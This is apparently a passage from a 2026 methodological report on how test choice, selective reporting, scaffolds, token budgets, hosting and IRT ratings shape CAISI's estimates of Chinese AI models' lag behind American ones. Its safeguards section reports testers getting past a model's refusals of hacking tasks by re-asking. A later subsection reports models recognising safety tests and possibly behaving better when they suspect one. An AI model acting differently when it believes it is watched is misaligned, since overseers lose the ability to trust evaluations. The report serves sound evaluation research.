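Of the 22 rows in DeepSeek's main table, eleven cover knowledge and reasoning, two very long documents, and nine agent work such as repairing software and searching the web. The table has no hacking tests or abstract puzzles, which are two of the three areas where V4 Pro did worst in CAISI's tests.

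Still, DeepSeek's choice of tests flattered its model less than one might expect. In the results table of *DeepSeek-V4*, Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro on 13 of the 21 rows that include both models, and GPT-5.4 beat it on 10 of 17 and tied on one. Most of the margins were small, so CAISI could read the table as showing rough parity. DeepSeek also included the long-document tests, on which Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by more than nine points. A company interested only in looking good would have left them out.

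None of CAISI's nine tests covers long documents. DeepSeek used two tests with up to a million tokens of text, and its V4 Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on both, by 83.5 to 76.3 and by 62.0 to 53.8. GPT-5.4 has no score on these tests because, according to DeepSeek, GPT-5.4's online service failed to answer many queries. An intelligence service that wants to search large archives would learn more from these two tests than from CAISI's mathematics tests.

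The nine tests also don't measure work in Chinese. On Chinese-SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese, V4 Pro scored 84.4 per cent, about eight points above Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The nine tests don't include MMMLU either, a multilingual knowledge test that CAISI used when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. CAISI reported a score of 83.2 for Kimi and 87.7 for GPT-5, so a test in several languages doesn't automatically favour the Chinese side.

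DeepSeek also compared models on everyday Chinese writing, where V4 Pro won 62.7 per cent of its contests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1 per cent. But on the hardest writing prompts, Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 beat V4 Pro by 52.0 to 45.9.

For office work, who sets the tasks can affect which model leads, as well as the size of the gap. DeepSeek wrote 30 professional tasks in Chinese, drawn from 13 industries, and had people mark the results without knowing which model had produced them. V4 Pro won or drew 63 per cent of the comparisons with Opus 4.6. But on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1619 to V4 Pro's 1554. Because DeepSeek chose its small set of tasks itself and the 63 per cent includes draws, its result is better evidence that V4 Pro is competitive at Chinese office work than that it is superior.

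Neither suite tests models on images, which helps V4 Pro because DeepSeek was still working on adding image support to its models. CAISI's PUMaC and SMT sets contain only problems that a model can solve from text. A suite with charts, scanned forms or engineering drawings would have widened the American lead considerably.

Both suites leave out factory work and most of what doctors, accountants and civil servants do. Some Chinese testers have begun to fill part of this gap. For example, a fifth of Fang and colleagues' 207,843 test items are private cases supplied by companies in fields such as finance and medicine. Even tests like these may not measure a country's economic strength.

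### Selective reporting and commitment in advance

A tester can also choose which tests to publish after seeing the results. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance typically moves the measured gap on each test by three points in either direction. If a developer runs 20 tests and publishes accurate scores for only the ten on which its own model did best, it will show an average lead of more than two points.

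Outsiders can seldom tell whether this has happened. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 report no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models have their best results. The leading models have saturated both tests, which would be an innocent reason to leave them out, but a developer may also drop a test for strategic reasons or to save money. Whatever the reason, an Indian official who wants to compare Indian models with these two American ones on either test has no scores from the American developers to use.

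*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests statistically whether developers report scores selectively or train towards the tests they publish. If they did, their models should look stronger on benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score than on those for which none had. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The eight developers included DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the check covered both countries, but it was coarse. A benchmark went into the first group if a single developer had reported it once, so the check reveals little about what another company left out of a particular release.

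Developers can also vary the model instead of the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table of such results combines scores from different models, so it does not describe any single model that people can download.

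The usual remedy in science is to fix the list of tests before anyone knows the results. CAISI says it did this for V4 Pro and did not select benchmarks according to how the model scored. This is an advantage over a developer's table because it rules out the trick with the 20 tests. CAISI's table also includes tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

But committing to a suite in advance doesn't make it neutral. CAISI knew from its September 2025 report that DeepSeek's models were weakest in hacking and software, and anyone who knew that could roughly predict a suite's result before committing to it. There is no sign that CAISI chose its fields because DeepSeek was weak in them, and an agency concerned with national security has good reason to test hacking. Its priorities still affect the size of the gap it measures, just as DeepSeek's interest in Chinese writing affects the tests that DeepSeek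 runs.

The commitment also applies to only one report at a time. CAISI used eight ability tests to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, and only four of them were among the nine it used for V4 Pro five months later. By July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a hacking test called ExploitBench. Testers have to replace saturated benchmarks, so some turnover is healthy. But each replacement is a new decision, and outsiders could check the commitment only if CAISI published the list before the model came out.

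CAISI was also more selective in presenting its results than in measuring them. One chart sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside tests from CAISI's suite, and the caption describes the CAISI tests as ones where V4 Pro lags behind American models. DeepSeek's main table also lacks FrontierScience and CAISI's three mathematics tests, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all four. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, so the chart's selection doesn't affect it, but a reader who looks only at the chart will see too strong a contrast.

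### Picking the best of many variants

Arena, the site on which developers preferred Kimi K3's code in July 2026, has no fixed list of questions. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could still influence the result by testing several private variants of a model, keeping the one with the highest rating and never revealing the others. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site, then called Chatbot Arena, in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

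Every rating contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. When several variants of a model are rated, the highest rating is therefore likely to be one that luck has raised, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

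How much a company gains in practice is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated result depends on a spread of ratings that the researchers picked arbitrarily. LMArena puts the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

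The operators are probably right that luck alone adds little once enough people have voted. But a company that keeps the luckier of two identical copies of a model still gains four places for a while, so the complaint stands even though the margins of error overlap. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

A company can gain more by tuning a variant to please voters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversational style, that differed substantially from the model it released to the public. More votes would not have corrected this, since the rating may have been accurate for the version Meta entered, which the public didn't have.

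Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before its release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after the release. A company that gets early access to the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena now publishes a list of retired models. But companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted to stop this by making every score permanent.

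The known cases of heavy private testing involve American companies. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI together received about 40 per cent of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30 per cent. Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. If it does, this unequal access to data helped closed American models more than Chinese ones, most of which are open-weight.

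### Which American model, and at what price

The choice of rival can move a result as much as the choice of tests. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in hacking. Opus 4.8, a newer model than the Opus 4.6 in the May evaluation, scored 48.4 per cent on the same test in CAISI's July report, so V4 Pro's gap to it would be about 16 points. Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, scored 65.6 per cent, about 34 points above V4 Pro. The size of the American lead in hacking therefore depends heavily on which American model the tester picks. DeepSeek's main table uses GPT-5.4 as its OpenAI rival and does not include GPT-5.5.

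To compare V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model of similar ability, CAISI removed American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because its method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

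One objection to the filter is that it excludes the models against which V4 Pro's price would look best. Many customers considering V4 Pro pay for a larger American model and want to know how much they would save by accepting slightly weaker results. They can't learn this from a comparison with a small, cheap model. Someone who sees only "5 out of 7" may conclude that the two countries' models cost about the same.

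There is a good case for the first half of the filter, because a low price means little if the model can't do the work. CAISI's overall ratings for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were close, at 800 and 749 respectively, and V4 Pro equalled or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests that both completed. The filter also made the comparison harder for V4 Pro by matching it with the American model that CAISI considered most competitive on cost. Winning on five of seven tests is therefore stronger evidence of good value than a win over an expensive model would have been.

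The price condition is harder to defend. Customers care about the cost of a finished task, and a model with expensive tokens may need far fewer of them. CAISI could have applied only the ability condition and then measured each remaining model's cost per task. Judging ability on the whole suite would also have been more consistent with the weight CAISI puts on hidden tests elsewhere in the same evaluation.

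Even between these two models, which is cheaper depends on the task. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, against $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini, and $3.48 per million tokens of output, against $4.50. For input the system had already stored, V4 Pro cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 mini. For the same number of tokens, V4 Pro is therefore more expensive for reading a large new document once, but cheaper for writing long answers or returning repeatedly to the same material. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, whereas customers pay for failed attempts too.

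## Elicitation: whether each model was tested at its best

Two testers can give the same questions to the same two models and measure different gaps because they run the models differently. Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's ability, including the choice of prompt, tools, settings, amount of computing and number of attempts. A tester who does this well for American models and badly for Chinese ones will overstate the American lead, and the opposite mistake will understate it.

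CAISI explained most of these choices in its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so it is a good case to examine in detail. NIST now lists a later CAISI publication on Z.ai, about GLM-5.3, a model released in August.

### Prompt and reasoning effort

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai publishes with the model. The prompt specifies an explanation, then a short exact answer, then a confidence score. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt. CAISI doesn't explain why, but a fixed format may help marking software find the final answer.

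With Z.ai's prompt, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 per cent on the three mathematics tests, about one point behind GPT-5.5. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have averaged roughly 88 to 92 per cent, 6 to 11 points behind. The July scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, so it seems to have used Z.ai's prompt only for GLM-5.2. Requiring the same prompt for every model would have made the Chinese model look clearly worse at mathematics than it is.

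Prompts often matter less than this. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance can produce on a 198-question test.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works through a problem before answering. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum effort. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI ran V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at "max" and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Each company defines its own levels, so the same label can mean different amounts of thinking, but running every model at a very high level is a reasonable way to measure maximum ability.

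*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which ranked eleven models on 642 software tasks, was less consistent in its effort settings. It ran the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at "max", but GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only at "high", although it ran other OpenAI and Anthropic models at "xhigh". Kimi K3 scored 97.5 per cent and GPT-6-Astra 96.9 per cent, a gap that chance or the difference in effort could explain.

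### The scaffold and its tools

In agent tests, the scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it sees and when it must stop. Several teams have measured the scaffold's effect by running the same model in different scaffolds. Epoch AI reports results for SWE-Bench Verified, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives figures for its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. *AgencyBench* (2026) includes an experiment with Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Vats and Golev tested two Chinese models on command-line tasks in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers AI research tasks.

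| Model | Tasks | Scaffolds compared | Change in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | SWE-Bench Verified | several | up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | SWE-Bench Verified | several | up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Opus 4.5 (US) | SWE-Bench Pro | standard, then Anthropic's Claude Code | from 45.9 to 55.4 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
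| GLM-4.6 (China) | 10 long scenarios | the benchmark's own, then Anthropic's | up 10.6 per cent | *AgencyBench* |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 (China) | 50 command-line tasks | three open-source scaffolds | 0 to 8 points | Vats and Golev |
| Kimi K2.7-Code (China) | 36 research tasks | Claude Code, then Moonshot's own | up 5.5 points | *Beyond Final Scores* |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 36 research tasks | Claude Code, then OpenAI's own | up 1.9 points | *Beyond Final Scores* |
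| Kimi K3 (China) | 642 software tasks | three general-purpose scaffolds | 1.7 points | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 642 software tasks | three general-purpose scaffolds | 0.9 points | Dan and colleagues |

The largest effects are bigger than many of the gaps testers want to measure, including the five points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 in CAISI's run of SWE-Bench Verified.

The newest models seem to depend less on the scaffold, but this may be partly because the test was easy for them. Kimi K3 solved 96 to 98 per cent of the 642 tasks, so no scaffold could have helped it much. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 41 in one scaffold and 45 in each of the others. That is a difference of eight points, but it could be chance on so few tasks. The score of Inkling, a weaker open-weight model in the same experiment, varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds on the full set. Epoch AI also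 found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If so, a poor choice of scaffold will usually lower scores more for the country that is behind.

One of the three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues used, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a tool for running commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. Kimi K3 did about as well with mini-swe-agent, but in one of the others it used half as many tokens per solved task, 1.3 million instead of 2.6 million. Vats and Golev found differences of up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. A scaffold that barely affects accuracy when tokens are plentiful could therefore affect it a lot under a tight token limit.

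Changing the scaffold doesn't always change how models rank. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code kept the same order in all three set-ups. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that whether the order holds depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that the models rank identically under different scaffolds, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, with wide margins of error.

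### Are identical settings fair?

CAISI ran all its agent tests in scaffolds based on one simple agent from Inspect. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI said it controlled scaffolds and token budgets "to ensure comparability". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has the same policy, which its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls a matter of fair comparison.

A common scaffold removes some advantages that don't come from the model. A company can tune its own scaffold for a popular test, or have it produce several solutions and submit the best. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares developers' published scores with the best results in open-source scaffolds. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5, which scored 77.6 per cent in an open-source scaffold. The difference for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points.

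Testing every model in the same scaffold can still favour some of them, because developers train models with particular tools and formats. In the AgencyBench experiment, closed models did best in their own developers' scaffolds. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also improved in Anthropic's scaffold, and the researchers suggest that their developers may have trained them to work with it. A tester who used Anthropic's scaffold for every model would therefore have favoured these two Chinese models as well as Anthropic's own.

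CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the American government's draft guidance on such choices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that testers should make reliability an aim in its own right, alongside accuracy.

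The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and institutions that includes the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China, has built on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers always to score answers in the same way, but to decide based on the test's purpose whether prompts and settings should also be the same. To find out what a model is capable of, testers may need to adapt the prompts and settings to it. The document leaves most questions about agents to other guidance, but the same reasoning applies to scaffolds.

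CAISI mixed two kinds of test when it evaluated GLM-5.2. It used Z.ai's own prompt and recommended settings, which suit a test of maximum ability, but ran the model in a common scaffold, which suits a comparison under equal conditions. UK AISI has a similar problem. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the institute did no special tuning for open-weight models and so probably underestimates their maximum ability slightly.

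The scaffold could account for some of CAISI's smaller gaps but probably not the largest. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5. If a better scaffold added 15 points to GLM-5.2's score and nothing to the others, GLM-5.2 would still be 4 points behind Opus 4.8 and 21 behind GPT-5.5. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a larger swing, of almost 48 points for a single model, on a reduced version of SWE-Bench Verified.

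Testers could run every model both in a common scaffold and in its developer's own, and publish both scores. This costs more, and a scaffold tuned on some tasks may help less on others. In *Beyond Final Scores*, an AI system used three tasks to improve the scaffold around another model, LongCat-2.0. LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 12 points on those tasks but only 6 on similar ones, with no clear gain on unrelated tasks. The international network therefore advises testers to tune on one part of a benchmark and report results only from another.

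Mixing the two approaches in one ranking is harder to defend. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own scaffolds and the Chinese models in mini-swe-agent. When they also tried Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in other scaffolds, the best of these raised each model's score by a point or less, so the mismatch probably did little harm. Nobody could have known that without the extra experiment.

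### The token budget

CAISI stops an agent when it has used a certain number of weighted tokens. CAISI calculates them as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. Total input grows quickly because an agent normally rereads the whole conversation at each step. Suppose the model writes 200,000 tokens during a conversation that grows steadily to 500,000 tokens over 80 steps. The conversation averages 250,000 tokens in length, so the model reads 20 million in total.

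| Kind of token | Number | Weight | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Unique input | 500,000 | 23% | 115,000 |
| Total input | 20,000,000 | 2% | 400,000 |
| Sum | | | 715,000 |

This run would fit within the 1 million limit for PortBench and the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond. The limit for SWE-Bench Verified is 500,000, so CAISI would stop the model before it finished.

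More than half of the count comes from rereading, so an agent that works in many small steps uses up its budget faster than one that does the same work in a few large steps. A model that reasons at great length also uses up its budget faster, because its output counts in full. The formula doesn't depend on nationality, but it can still favour one country if that country's models tend to work in fewer steps or write less.

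The weights are closer to the prices of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model in CAISI's cost comparison, than to those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. At the prices CAISI used in May, rereading stored text costs 1.7 per cent as much per token as output with GPT-5.4 mini, but only 0.4 per cent with V4 Pro. If the system in the example above stored all repeated text, rereading would make up about half of the bill for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 per cent for V4 Pro. A limit in dollars would therefore let V4 Pro reread much more. But prices also reflect commercial strategy, so this does not prove that the weights are wrong.

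CAISI's two reports don't give the number of runs that hit the limit. Many of those runs might have failed anyway, since Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. UK AISI first gave models 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 short hacking tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, it still matched the Chinese models with the same American ones.

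On long tasks, a small token budget can make the weaker model look stronger than it is. In "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, a model has up to 100 million tokens to complete 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so with the full budget it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A tester with a much smaller budget would have seen no difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

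Some testers limit time instead. Dan and colleagues gave each model 50 minutes per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 runs, although 65 of those passed on the work completed by then. Under a time limit, scores depend partly on server speed, which could put an open-weight model on slow rented hardware at a disadvantage.

### The number of attempts

Kimi K3's results on the same simulated network show how much the number of attempts matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. K3 is far behind on average success rate, but level with the other two if the measure is whether a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts.

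A company that wants a dependable assistant should look at the average success rate, while someone defending a network has to worry about a single success. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulation has no defenders who might notice the failed attempts.

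Equal numbers of attempts also don't mean equal spending. UK AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra runs help only on tasks that V4 Pro sometimes solves, and on "The Last Ones" it got less far on average than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5.

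### Numerical precision and hosting

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a format that saves memory by rounding the model's parameters from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. It chose this version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its users.

This is the right choice for measuring what Z.ai's customers get. But rounding can reduce a model's ability, and anyone with enough hardware can run the full version of an open-weight model. A tester who wants to know the most that GLM-5.2 could do for an attacker should also test that version.

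CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services, which the models' developers have a strong incentive to keep working properly. CAISI runs open-weight models itself, so it has to set up the software, and mistakes will usually lower the score. Setup mistakes are therefore mainly a risk for the Chinese models.

Experiments by Epoch AI suggest that the risk is serious. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, and every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted technical errors as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so these differences are larger than a careful tester would report.

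The hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3, but governments mostly want to test new models. The way a tester's software communicates with a model can also affect its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the industry's usual one. OpenAI reported a difference of up to 3 points for a similar change.

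CAISI ran the models itself, which protected it from other companies' errors and kept its private tasks away from Chinese companies, but it could still make its own errors. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before the planned release of its weights, the hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some of the hacking tests. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

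CAISI checked its set-up for GLM-5.2 by repeating two tests, GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported. For V4 Pro it repeated only GPQA-Diamond. A badly configured model would probably fail such a check, but the check could miss a small loss in performance because GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of two points.

A bigger weakness is that both tests consist of short questions. An agent has to call tools in the right format and keep track of a long conversation, and GPQA-Diamond requires neither. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro almost exactly matched DeepSeek's own, but its SWE-Bench Verified score was about seven points lower. CAISI's explanation is that its prompt, scaffold and budget differ from other testers'. That may well be right, but the GPQA-Diamond check can't confirm it.

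CAISI could investigate why its score is lower than DeepSeek's by running V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified in DeepSeek's scaffold, with DeepSeek's limit of 500 steps. If the score rose to about 80 per cent, the scaffold and step limit would explain the difference. If it stayed at 74 per cent, either the hosting would be lowering the score or DeepSeek's figure would be too high.

Agent scores can also change between runs by the same institution. In early July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent (standard error 0.9 points) on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In their joint report two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI scored the model at 24 per cent on the same benchmark and did not explain the change.

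### Safeguards

Developers usually protect closed models against misuse in two ways. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that block others. For the ability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters switched off. All models, including GLM-5.2, kept the refusals they had learned in training.

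Switching off the filters makes sense in a test of ability, because testers can't learn what a model can do from a request it blocks. But the public can't use the unfiltered versions. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent without its filters, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. An ordinary user who asks one of the American models for this kind of help may get much less than its score suggests. When CAISI tested ten of the tasks with each model's normal safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused nothing. The American models' lead in hacking ability is therefore probably larger than their lead in the help an attacker could get from them.

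Refusals can also lower a Chinese model's score. UK AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a finished program works. UK AISI got round these refusals by asking again a few times. A tester who counted each refusal as a failure would have underestimated the model. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, but CAISI did not test any model altered in this way.

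### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a study in which Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent on recognising the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chinese models had risen from almost zero to near the American level within a few months, and that Kimi K2.6 reached 60 per cent.

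Neo Research tested behaviour, and its results don't show that recognising a test changes a model's score in mathematics or programming. The risk is greater in safety comparisons. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the comparison will favour the country whose models suspect one more often, which on these figures is still the United States.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report when a model writes that it may be in a test, and warns that a model can suspect this without writing it down. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report compares how often Chinese and American models comply with dangerous requests, but does not report how often any of them recognised the test.

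## How scores become percentages, ratings and months of lag

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced nine percentages. To convert these into a lag of eight months, CAISI gave each model an overall rating and then looked for an earlier American model with a rating similar to DeepSeek's.

### From solved tasks to a rating

A simple average of scores is fair only if every model took the same tests. CAISI's May 2026 chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Testers retire easy benchmarks as models improve, so the oldest and newest models have few tests in common. Schools face the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory (IRT) deals with it by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from a table showing which test-taker answered which questions correctly.

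CAISI uses the simplest version, which statisticians call the one-parameter or Rasch model. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

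p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels out. The stronger model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 points mean ten times the odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in ratings / 400)

GPT-5.5, at 1260, is 460 points above V4 Pro, at 800, so its odds are 10^1.15, or about 14, times as high. Opus 4.6, at 999, has about three times V4 Pro's odds. What 14 times the odds means in percentages depends on the task:

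| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, not to scores on whole benchmarks. On the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, scores of 71 and 32 per cent give an odds ratio of only about five. The ratio shrinks when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro had a 90 per cent chance on half of the tasks and a 2 per cent chance on the rest, it would score 46 per cent. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on each task, would score about 61 per cent, and the odds ratio between the two scores would be below two.

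Nobody can observe θ or δ directly. A computer adjusts all of them until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded results as well as possible, usually by maximising this sum over all models and tasks:

Σ w × [x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

Here x is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, and w is the task's weight. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and gave the benchmarks within each field equal weight. If only the nine benchmarks in its DeepSeek table counted, and each benchmark's weight were split equally among its tasks, one of the 30 OTIS-AIME mathematics problems would count about 11 times as much as one of the 489 repairs in SWE-Bench Verified.

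At the best fit, each model's predicted weighted total of successes equals its actual weighted total. Models that took the same tests therefore rank in the order of their weighted averages. IRT puts models that took different tests on one scale, but the result still depends just as much on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

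### From a rating to a lag

CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro similar to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI dates GPT-5's release to 7 August 2025 and V4 Pro's to 24 April 2026, eight and a half months later. CAISI rounds this to about eight months.

The error in the ratings can also be converted into time. CAISI plots GPT-5's rating without printing the number, but V4 Pro's rating of 800 is a reasonable substitute because CAISI calls the two models similar. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 rated 460 points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, so the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±28 points, or about two weeks of progress in either direction.

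GPT-5's rating is uncertain too. If its error is the same size and independent, the difference between the two ratings is uncertain by ±40 points, or about three weeks. Progress was also uneven. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and was rated only 199 points higher, a gain of about 33 points a month. At that slower rate, ±40 points is about five weeks.

Changing the tests has a much larger effect. On CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro did slightly better on average than Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. With only those tests, the estimated lag would have been less than three months instead of eight.

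The GLM-5.2 assessment also indicates how sensitive the lag is. CAISI matched Z.ai's model with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. At 54 points a month, four months is more than 200 points, or over three times the odds. Yet the average scores of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within about a percentage point of each other in each of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only in hacking, where it scored 39 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32 per cent for V4 Pro.

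GLM-5.2 may really be much better at hacking. But CAISI had also dropped the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly, and added ExploitBench, which V4 Pro did not take. The new fit may also have moved V4 Pro's rating. The drop in the lag from eight months in May to six in July therefore shouldn't be treated as a measurement of Chinese progress.

Outsiders can't fully check the match with GPT-5 either. CAISI's report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking includes its 2025 scores for GPT-5, and four of those tests are also in the DeepSeek evaluation:

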